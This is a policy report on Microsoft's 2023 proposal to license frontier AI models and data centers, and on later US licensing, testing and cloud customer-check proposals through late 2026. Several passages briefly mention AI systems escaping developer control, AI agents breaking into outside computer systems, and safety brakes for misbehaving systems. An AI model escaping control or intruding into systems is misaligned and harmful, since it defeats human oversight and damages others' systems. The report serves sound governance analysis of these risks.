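# Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license AI data centers, and what became of it

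## What Microsoft proposed in May 2023

Microsoft proposed licensing AI data centers in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint), a 42-page policy paper published on May 25, 2023. Microsoft asked governments to license both the few most capable AI models and the data centers where companies build and run them. A license here means a government permission that a company must hold before it begins an activity and that the government can withdraw. Microsoft also wanted the data center operators to know who their customers are and to be able to shut down AI systems that control things like power grids.

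An AI data center is a facility with large numbers of specialized chips. Microsoft runs many such facilities, so it would itself have needed the license it proposed. It is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies (Amazon and Google are others) that operate cloud data centers at the largest scale and rent out computing power over the internet.

Microsoft made its proposal during the debate over GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released in March 2023. On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The licensing agency he proposed could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He also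 said it should be able to revoke licenses. Nine days later Microsoft endorsed his call in the Blueprint and added a license for the data centers that support the models.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, and the deal made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the only cloud on which OpenAI could operate, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4 to its own business customers. In May 2023, any rule about where companies may train or run such a model would therefore have applied to Microsoft's own data centers.

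### Applications, models and data centers

Microsoft based its scheme on a five-layer technology stack, in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it. The Blueprint puts applications such as ChatGPT at the top. They send requests to a model through the second layer, an application programming interface (API). The third layer is the trained model itself, such as GPT-4, the fourth is the software that speeds up training and running the model, and the fifth is the data center. Microsoft proposed legal duties for applications, models and data centers, but no separate duties for the API and software layers.

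Microsoft wanted little new law for AI applications. It advised governments to enforce existing laws and to give their agencies and courts more expertise. For example, a bank that may not discriminate by race when granting mortgages may not do so using AI either. Microsoft did want new laws for the most capable models and their data centers, preferably administered by a new agency, because larger models had shown abilities that their developers did not predict and could not observe at a smaller scale. Some of these abilities came to light only after a limited release to users. Microsoft thought developers had so far held themselves to high standards, but it did not think society should depend on their self-restraint.

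The Blueprint's example of the bottom layer is a data center just west of Des Moines, Iowa, which Microsoft built exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft says the site holds a single supercomputer with more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Each GPU server can exchange 400 gigabits of data per second with the rest of the machine. Microsoft ranked the system among the world's top five supercomputers when it opened in 2020. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, emphasized the site when he presented the paper in Washington, in a speech also titled *Governing AI*. He said that everyone was talking about GPT-4 and nobody asked where it came from. Extraordinary engineers in California had made it, he said, "but it was really made in Iowa", next to cornfields.

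Much of the argument for licensing data centers is that they are far harder to move or hide than trained models. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Microsoft called it trivial to move them from one country to another. But in 2023 nobody could train a model like GPT-4 without something like ten thousand GPUs, with their power supply and network. Microsoft therefore called data centers "an effective control point".

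The example applies less well to running models. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-4, Microsoft ran it for users in several countries. The data centers that do this also need many GPUs but, as Microsoft noted, not the same highly specialized infrastructure. A licensing agency would so have to deal with a few very large training sites and a greater number of more scattered sites that run the trained models.

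### The license for models

Microsoft wanted the license to apply only to "highly capable" models, but it did not define exactly which models would qualify. The Blueprint suggests starting with a compute threshold, an amount of computation (counted in arithmetic operations) above which a model's developer would need a license, but does not specify the amount.

Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate before training how many operations a run will take, and a regulator can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they were used. But Microsoft thought the measure was imperfect and unlikely to last. As researchers improve their algorithms, they need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. A new type of model could also completely change the relation between computation and ability.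 Microsoft therefore proposed starting with a computation threshold and moving "in short order" to one based on capability. A model would then need a license if it showed high ability in areas that matter for safety and security, or if it represented a breakthrough that people should understand better before going further.

If developers cannot predict what a large model will be able to do, as Microsoft argued in its case for regulation, they cannot know before training whether the model will cross this second threshold, which is based on capability. Yet Microsoft also wanted regulators to hear of large training runs in advance. The law would probably still need some measure of size for that purpose, whatever test decided which finished models needed a license. Microsoft did not address this problem, and it described the work on defining dangerous capabilities as still at an early stage.

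Under the proposed requirements, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run. The developer would assess the risks, looking in particular for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and its staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release. Microsoft wanted "multiple checkpoints along the way", which suggests that the regulator or the developer could halt the work partway, but it did not describe what would happen at a checkpoint. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the level of risk found and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. Monitoring would continue after release to check that the safeguards worked and that the model stayed under human control.

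Smith described the procedure more simply in his speech. Before a developer could deploy such a model, the agency would learn about its testing and the model would have to meet safety requirements. He compared the license to the approvals that airplanes, automobiles and some new foods need. He wanted the agency to decide quickly so that licensing would not slow innovation. Licensed developers would keep reporting problems to the government as they arose.

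Aviation authorities work from detailed technical standards and refuse airplane designs that fail them, but the Blueprint has no such standards for models. Microsoft listed what a developer would have to do (notify, assess, test, monitor) without naming a result at which the regulator should say no. The company offered to share its specialized knowledge and help governments write the requirements. That was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone outside a few companies had worked with such models, but it also meant that future license holders would help draft the terms of their licenses.

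Microsoft also wanted license holders and the regulator to share information regularly, so that the regulator would learn of important developments in time to act on them. It intended the national regime to serve as a basis for cooperation between countries.

### The license for data centers

The Blueprint presents the data center license as a way to enforce the model license. Microsoft argued that effective enforcement would require governments to go "one layer deeper" and regulate the facilities where developers build and run the models. It compared this licensing to the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure.

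To obtain a license, an operator would have to show technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and "potentially" compliance with export controls, the rules restricting which technology may leave a country. The chart summarizing the scheme includes export compliance without the "potentially". Microsoft did not define safety architecture, but the duties it lists afterwards suggest it mostly meant equipment and procedures that let the operator step in when an AI system misbehaves.

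Companies other than hyperscalers could also get a license. A power company, or a model developer that preferred not to rent, could build its own AI infrastructure and qualify. Microsoft expected developers to have several licensed vendors to choose from.

The license would carry four continuing duties. The operator would have to protect the models on its machines against attack, which Microsoft thought would include exchanging threat intelligence with the developer and a regulator. In certain cases, it would have to identify the customers who use a model. It could help enforce export controls as those develop. It would also have to make sure that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure have safety brakes.

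The duty about customers comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer", or KYC. To prevent money laundering and the financing of crime, a bank must verify who its customers are, judge the risk each presents, and watch transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft extended the principle to cloud, customer and content, and called the result KY3C. It proposed that developers should know the cloud that hosts their models, that whoever deals directly with customers should know who they are, and that the public should be able to recognize AI-generated content.

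The "know your cloud" duty connects the two licenses. A developer that wanted to train a successor to GPT-4 would have to notify the regulator and use only a licensed data center. The data center's operator, which would have to know its customers, could check that the developer held the license it needed. If the operator then saw chips running in a pattern consistent with a large training run, it would report this to the regulator for further investigation, under an option that Microsoft suggested as "one possible approach". The regulator could then compare the operator's report with the developer's notice. To avoid the regime, a developer would need to find an operator willing to risk its own license, or assemble a machine like the one in Iowa without anyone noticing.

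This is the strongest part of the design, but it depends on the developer and the operator being separate companies. When a developer runs its own data center, as Microsoft expressly allowed, the notice and the report come from the same firm, and comparing them is a much weaker check. The Blueprint has no extra safeguard for that case.

A safety brake is a built-in way for people to disengage or shut down an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Smith often compared it to the brake that catches an elevator when the cable breaks. In an interview three days after the launch, published in CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), he also compared it to the circuit breakers in people's homes, and said that safety brakes should be installed before the technology becomes dangerous. The company that runs an electrical grid, for example, would have one brake, and the licensed data center would have another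 in case the first failed.

### Whether the license covers training

The Blueprint is unclear about which data centers Microsoft wanted governments to license. The sentence on page 21 that introduces the requirement, printed in bold, applies it to data centers "used for the testing or deployment" of highly capable models. Read literally, this excludes a facility that only trains them, so it might exclude the supercomputer in Iowa, the paper's only example. The chart three pages earlier has a license for "training and deployment". The foreword, and a sentence just above the one in bold, describe the infrastructure on which models are "developed and deployed".

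The wording about models also varies, in nearly the opposite way. In the prose, a company needs a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. In the chart, the row for models lists safety requirements before release and then a license only for deployment, while training appears in the row for data centers. Under the chart's version, a developer could train a model without holding a license itself, as long as it did so in a licensed data center.

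Most of the evidence favors the wider reading, on which training sites need a license. Microsoft wanted operators to report large training runs, which would make little sense if the places where training happens were exempt. Its argument for regulating AI through data centers rests on what it takes to build a model. In his speech, Smith also applied license holders' obligations to developing models as well as deploying them. "Testing" in the bold sentence may be a slip for "training", but a statute would have to make clear which is meant. A law that covered only testing and deployment would not reach a dangerous model until its developer had made it, when someone might already have copied or stolen the weights. Covering training would give the regulator a chance to act earlier and authority over the largest and most secret sites.

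### Inspection and penalties

Microsoft described its licensing regime on pages 20 to 22 of the Blueprint. It supported a new regulator to run the regime, which would receive advance notice from developers, operators' reports on large uses of computation, and intelligence about threats through an exchange. The Blueprint never mentions on-site inspection, in which officials enter a facility to check records, equipment or activity. The word "inspection" appears only on page 23, where Microsoft supports a national registry of high-risk AI systems that the public could consult.

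Throughout Microsoft's proposal, the government would rely on reports from companies. Large training runs would go to the regulator "for further investigation", but Microsoft did not say how officials would investigate. Governments would make sure that operators of AI in critical infrastructure regularly test their systems, but the operators would do the testing. Microsoft also expected close and regular coordination between each operator, its data center provider and the regulators. In a separate section on government purchasing, it suggested that suppliers of important AI systems self-attest that they follow a federal framework for managing AI risks.

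Banking is an awkward model in this respect, because bank supervisors send examiners into banks to look at files and question staff. Microsoft borrowed a bank's duty to check its customers but left out these examinations.

The Blueprint does not mention inspection, but this does not show that Microsoft would have refused it. Microsoft called its proposals early ideas that needed further development, and promised to support "effective enforcement". The paper also leaves out fines, appeals and how a regulator would withdraw a license, a power that Altman had mentioned to the senators the week before, and these omissions do not imply that Microsoft expected a license without sanctions. A legislature that took up the idea would very likely have added inspection along with these other provisions, and the comparison with telecommunications and critical infrastructure gave it a reason to. Still,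 the Blueprint contains no agreement by Microsoft to let any government inspect its data centers.

### Microsoft's own interest

Commentators noticed at once that the proposal suited Microsoft. GeekWire pointed out that the company had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, and that few competitors could match those resources in dealing with a licensing agency. In *Microsoft*, an article for Fortune, Kahn (2023) reported the fear of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to suit their business and use licenses to keep rivals out. Google, however, did not call for a new agency in its own paper that week, and preferred to have existing regulators apply their powers to AI.

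Smith anticipated the charge in his speech. "The truth is we fit in at every layer," he said of Microsoft, adding that start-ups would develop applications, many people would create models, and any company could build and operate its own data center. He was right in principle, since the license would be open to all who met the conditions, but this does not address the point about cost. Cybersecurity and physical security at the level Microsoft had in mind are expensive, and a hyperscaler can spread the expense over many customers.

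Kahn also raised two technical problems. One start-up, Together, had proposed to train large models on a network of idle computers, including laptops, which would bypass the licensed data centers. For a model of GPT-4's size, this was a remote prospect in 2023. Servers in Iowa exchanged data at 400 gigabits per second, 4,000 times the speed of a 100-megabit home connection. The more immediate problem was that anyone can download a model's published weights and run the model on any suitable machine, with no operator to check the customer. Microsoft's requirement that companies deploy highly capable models only in licensed data centers seems to rule out publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. The Blueprint does not spell this out, although Microsoft did cite the view of many experts that keeping weights secret would be essential for security.

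Microsoft's stake in the matter has since changed along with its contract with OpenAI. In October 2025 the two companies restructured their partnership. OpenAI committed itself to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the right to be offered OpenAI's computing business before others, as Microsoft (2025) announced. Microsoft came out of the restructuring with roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, a holding worth about $135 billion, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. In April 2026 they loosened the tie further. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, but OpenAI may now serve all its products from any provider. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which is no longer exclusive. (That license is a commercial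 contract and has nothing to do with the government permission in the Blueprint.)

Microsoft's financial link to OpenAI has still grown stronger. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, more than Xbox or search and advertising did. That was almost 11 percent of Microsoft's sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The same article put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 24 percent in September, down from 25 percent in June. Microsoft did not disclose how much of the money paid for cloud services and how much was its contractual share of OpenAI's revenue.

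The end of Microsoft's exclusivity matters more to the licensing scheme than the revenue. In May 2023, a regulator could have asked Microsoft alone about what OpenAI was training. OpenAI has since made agreements with Amazon's cloud service, Oracle, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. "Know your cloud" would now mean checking the licenses of at least five companies, and a regulator would have to combine their reports to see all of OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also introduced seven of its own AI models in 2026, including one trained from scratch without material from OpenAI's models. If a later model in that series crossed the threshold, Microsoft would be both developer and data center operator, and the Blueprint's two licenses check each other least when one company holds both.

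## The Senate licensing framework and the dispute over licenses

Less than four months after Microsoft published the Blueprint, two US senators proposed a licensing regime of their own. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman testify in May. On September 8, 2023, they announced a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", an outline of about 500 words for a law they had not yet written. Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

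### What the senators proposed

The senators' outline, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, would require licenses for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Microsoft had asked for a model license only at the frontier and thought that existing law could handle most uses of AI. The senators' version would therefore cover many more companies. Even a small firm selling facial recognition software based on a modest model would need a license, because the outline has no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies.

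The framework's wording leaves some doubt about how strict the license would be. Companies "should be required to register" with an independent oversight body, and registering usually means giving notice rather than asking permission. But the senators also made a license conditional on the developer maintaining programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. Like Microsoft, they named no test result at which the government should refuse a license.

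The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". It would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with enforcement powers. It would also monitor the technology and its economic effects, such as those on employment, and run a public database of models and incidents. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to keep the industry from capturing the agency or hiring away its officials in the hope of favors. People harmed by an AI system could still sue the company, even if it held a license.

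The power to audit goes beyond the Blueprint, in which the government relies on reports from companies. Read literally, the power covers only applicants and would end once a company had its license, which the senators are very unlikely to have intended. They did not specify whether auditors would read documents, test models or enter buildings. They also proposed no license for data centers, so officials auditing OpenAI would not necessarily have entered the Microsoft facilities where OpenAI trained its models.

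### What Smith endorsed and what he added

Smith testified before the subcommittee on September 12. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step towards effectively regulating" AI. He said Microsoft supported licensing under an independent oversight body, although he saw "a large variety of hugely important details" to work through. He was a little more cautious about licensing the developers of highly capable models, which he thought was "appropriate for Congress to consider."

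Smith then proposed a license for operators of cloud infrastructure, which the senators had left out, with conditions taken from the Blueprint. He described this infrastructure as the layer where companies develop and run highly capable models, which supports the wider reading of the Blueprint, that the license covers training sites. But he omitted the Blueprint's suggestion that operators report apparent training runs. In his testimony, only the developer gives notice of training, so the regulator would have nothing to check that notice against.

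Smith mentioned the oversight body's audits without objecting to them, and in the same sentence suggested that the body might best monitor technological developments "in partnership with licensees". Microsoft had thus welcomed a framework in which a national regulator audits AI developers, but that did not commit it to accepting audits of its data centers. Under Smith's own addition, a cloud provider would meet continuing requirements "proving" that it protects its infrastructure. He did not say who would check the proof or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

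Smith also saw more agreement in the framework than there was. He treated the senators' call for "safety brakes" as support for devices that shut down a failing system, but their examples were a notice to people when AI makes decisions about them and a right to human review.

He took no position on open models, those with published weights. He listed the effect of licensing on them and the value of an innovative open-source ecosystem among the details that Congress should "deeply consider". This left a large question open, because Microsoft wanted licensed models to run only in licensed data centers.

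### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), whose authors included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, made one of the fullest early cases for regulation of this kind. It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave three reasons why ordinary regulation fits such models badly: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model after its release, and capabilities spread because others can steal a model, copy it or build a similar one.

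If those claims are right, the government needs to act before a model is released. Courts normally punish a company after it has done harm, and the threat of punishment is supposed to make it careful. That works poorly when the developer does not know what its model can do and cannot recall it after release. If a model with published weights turns out to help people make a biological weapon, fining the developer does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

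The paper therefore proposed standards for developers, registration and reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. One option for securing compliance was a license, and another was a supervisory authority that would enforce the standards without licensing anyone. The paper argued that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, but that licensing would become justified if models passed a high threshold of danger. Its case for licenses was more cautious than Microsoft's or the senators'.

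A license also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must satisfy an official before selling a model and bears the cost of any delay. Under a disclosure law, the company can sell the model unless an official finds a problem and has the power to act on it. Supporters see this shift as the purpose of licensing, while opponents object to it because delays also harm customers waiting for a useful model.

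### Whether licenses protect incumbents

Economists distrusted licenses long before AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which members of a trade can use to keep out competitors. The same reasoning applies to AI, where the fixed costs of compliance burden the smallest applicants most.

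Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing could increase safety risks by concentrating the market. If licensing leaves a few companies to supply the models behind most products, they argued, a weakness in one model becomes a weakness in every product that uses it.

Supporters can answer that the cost of computing had already concentrated the market. A company that can pay for ten thousand GPUs can also pay for a compliance department, so a license required only at the frontier would exclude few companies that the price of chips had not already excluded. This argument works for models like GPT-4 but is weak for the other half of the Senate framework, because a facial recognition start-up doesn't need a supercomputer. Later drafters accepted the argument, and a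 House discussion draft of June 2026 would bind only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

An exemption for small companies does not stop large ones from influencing the regulator. The senators' conflict-of-interest rules partly address that danger, but an agency that relies on companies for knowledge may come to share their view even if nobody on its staff wants a job with them. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. On that view, companies that lobby against any law are a more typical worry than companies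 that ask for a strict license.

Microsoft stood to gain mostly from the data center license. Developers of highly capable models would have had to use licensed infrastructure, and Microsoft could probably have met the security requirements early. A smaller cloud company would have had to spend money to meet them before it could compete for those customers. Smaller operators could qualify, but neither the Blueprint nor the testimony proposed lighter requirements for them or help with the cost.

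An agency that can withdraw a license can close a company's most valuable sites, so licensing would also have put Microsoft at risk at every AI data center it ran. Google had much the same advantages of size but preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, so size alone does not explain why Microsoft asked for a license. Microsoft's self-interest is a good reason to let someone else write the requirements, but it does not settle whether licensing would make AI safer.

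### Open models

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model, learns of harmful incidents only by chance, and cannot withdraw the model if the government revokes its license. Any license that imposes duties after release would therefore be hard for an open developer to keep. Universities and small companies that build on open models would lose the next generation of them.

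Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a government could enforce such a regime. Licensing can hold back a dangerous capability only if nearly everyone able to train the model complies, and that group grows as training gets cheaper. Supporters can reply that a delay still has value. A rule limited to frontier models would not affect existing open models, and if it delayed the most capable ones by a year or two, hospitals, software companies and governments would have time to prepare. But this is a smaller benefit than people might expect from a license. The rule would provide that time only once for each new level of capability, and only where developers in other countries did not publish an equivalent model first.

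### Thresholds and expertise

Microsoft itself expected any compute threshold to go out of date. The threshold would need frequent revision, but Congress seldom revises anything quickly. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in its analysis of the Senate framework that a government must settle basic definitions before it can license AI firms "appropriately". The senators had offered only two examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition.

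Hawley and Blumenthal first set a numerical threshold in a 2025 bill, at 10^26 operations. If each of the 10,000 GPUs in Iowa could sustain 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform 10^18 a second and take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach it. GPT-4, the senators' own example in 2023, was therefore probably below the threshold. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

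The last objection is that the officials deciding on licenses would lack expertise, since no agency could match the salaries that AI companies paid people who understood frontier models. An official who cannot judge a safety test will tend either to approve whatever the company submits or to refuse out of caution. The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues relied partly on outside experts to examine models, and legislators have since proposed other ways to find expertise. The 2025 bill would place testing in the Department of Energy, with classified evaluations and teams of testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The House draft of June 2026 would give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already runs voluntary model tests with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

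That draft would also require large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, personnel and systems. This is more access than anything in the Blueprint would require. The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. Licensing the auditors gives the government some control over them and requires fewer government experts than examining every model directly.

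### From a license to a testing program

The licensing framework never became law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in a copy from September 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a different bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Blumenthal had hoped to finish a detailed proposal two years earlier.

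The bill would require developers of systems above the threshold to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the training. It would not require a license, but nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these obligations. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, roughly a thousandth of Microsoft's daily sales in the quarter that ended in September 2026, so a court would have to set a fine far above the minimum to have much effect on a company of that size.

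The bill's ban on deploying a system without joining the program resembles a licensing requirement, but it doesn't give the government the power to refuse a release. The Department of Energy would test a system and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill doesn't let the Secretary of Energy forbid a release because of bad results, or require the tests to finish first, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed. The bill is clearer than Smith was about open models. It counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, so the developer would have to join the program beforehand. That is sensible, because the government has nothing left to withhold after publication. However, the ban would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that posts its weights online.

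The senators had not dropped licensing altogether, but their bill asks only for proposals. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The plan would also have to outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring is close to the operator reports that Microsoft had suggested in 2023, but it might be more intrusive, since continuous automated reporting leaves less to the company's judgment.

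S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists that referral as the latest action. Almost a year later, in September 2026, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

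### State laws without licenses

States acted sooner and imposed lighter requirements. California's governor signed SB 53 on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for incident reports. Illinois followed with SB 315. The three states rely on disclosure, reporting or audits, and none requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model.

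Disclosure laws avoid several of the objections to licensing. A state needs fewer experts to receive reports than to approve models, and it cannot shut out newcomers by denying them licenses. But disclosure gives up the main benefit of licensing, which is the power to block a dangerous model before release. A developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a careful account of a dangerous model and then releasing it. The state can penalize a company that breaks its duties, but by then the model is already in use.

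The frontier duties in the House draft of June 2026 appear to draw on the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to DLA Piper lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would replace the three state laws with national rules.

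### Licensing returns in late 2026

Most federal proposals of late 2026 would not license developers, but several would let the government intervene against a particular model or company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organizations that assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

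Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that other senators were working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties.

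Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a narrower draft bill. Under it, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would carry the burden of proof, which the license Smith endorsed in 2023 would have placed on the company.

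Only Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, has proposed a full license again. On October 1, 2026, she released a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. She modeled it on national bank charters and on the testing required for nuclear materials, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and that federal safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

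Microsoft would find this license much harder to accept than the one it proposed. Jayapal includes the government inspectors that the Blueprint left out. She would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so Microsoft would probably have to give up one of the businesses. Her ban on cross-equity stakes could threaten its stake in OpenAI too. It is unclear how far these rules would reach, because the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how the separation would apply to particular corporate structures.

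The charter is also far from becoming law. By late November Jayapal had not turned it into a bill. It would require Congress to vote on each large AI company, but the House had not yet voted on a major AI safety bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a licensing law would need Republican support there. It would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

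## Customer checks for cloud computing

Customer checks have come closer to becoming US law than either of the licenses Microsoft proposed. A government can require them without licensing anyone, by ordering cloud providers to identify the people who rent their chips. Between 2023 and 2026, an executive order, a proposed federal rule, a California bill and an export control bill all took up the idea. Microsoft wanted the checks to prevent the misuse of powerful models and help a regulator notice unlicensed training, but federal officials have increasingly wanted them to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy.

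### Who would have to know whom

Two of the duties in KY3C, Microsoft's version of "know your customer", concern data centers. Developers must know their cloud, and companies must know their customers. Smith told the Senate that knowing the cloud would reduce the risk of attackers using weaknesses in a data center to corrupt the models running there. A developer would meet this duty by choosing a licensed data center. Without data center licensing, "know your cloud" requires almost nothing, which may be why none of the later US measures included it.

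The Blueprint assigns the duty to know the customer differently in two places. The foreword gives it to the company that deals directly with the customer, which could be the developer, the application maker or the cloud operator. For example, OpenAI would check ChatGPT's users, and Microsoft would check a hospital that bought access to GPT-4 through Azure. Later, the paper gives the duty to the cloud operator that runs the model, so Microsoft might have to check ChatGPT's users as well. Microsoft conceded that it had not worked out who should collect and keep the data. Four months later, Smith named the cloud operator first and added developers and application companies "depending on the scenario".

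Microsoft limited these checks to sensitive or high-risk uses. Smith said the aim was to keep AI companies from unwittingly helping people commit theft or fraud, and that the law had to weigh this against privacy and freedom of expression. He thought the law could serve both aims if it targeted the riskiest uses. The limit is also practical, because an AI service may have millions of users, most of whom want help with an email or a recipe. Verifying all of them would be expensive and would create a large store of identity documents that could be stolen.

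Neither the Blueprint nor the testimony defines a sensitive use for this purpose. Microsoft had run an internal "sensitive use" review program since 2019 and had completed roughly 600 reviews by May 2023, but the program examined proposed uses of AI and did not verify customers' identities. If checks are limited to sensitive uses, a provider must find out what a customer intends to do before it knows whether it has to check that customer. A fraudster will describe something harmless, so providers would have to rely partly on detecting suspicious behavior. According to Smith, leading cloud companies already did this, using machine learning to find malicious accounts and assess new ones for fraud.

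Microsoft's suggestion that operators report computing "consistent with large training runs" covers people who rent chips to make a model, whereas the customer duty covers people who use a finished one. The reporting would apply to both domestic and foreign customers, with no test of sensitivity. Microsoft did not specify how much computing would trigger a report, when the operator would have to send it or what it would contain.

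### Egan and Heim's scheme

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, filled in many of these details in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They cited Microsoft's proposal as evidence that the industry would cooperate, but warned that the government would need outside expertise to avoid regulatory capture.

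Their scheme would apply above a threshold of total computation. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so a customer at that level could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and might lower it as algorithms improved or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

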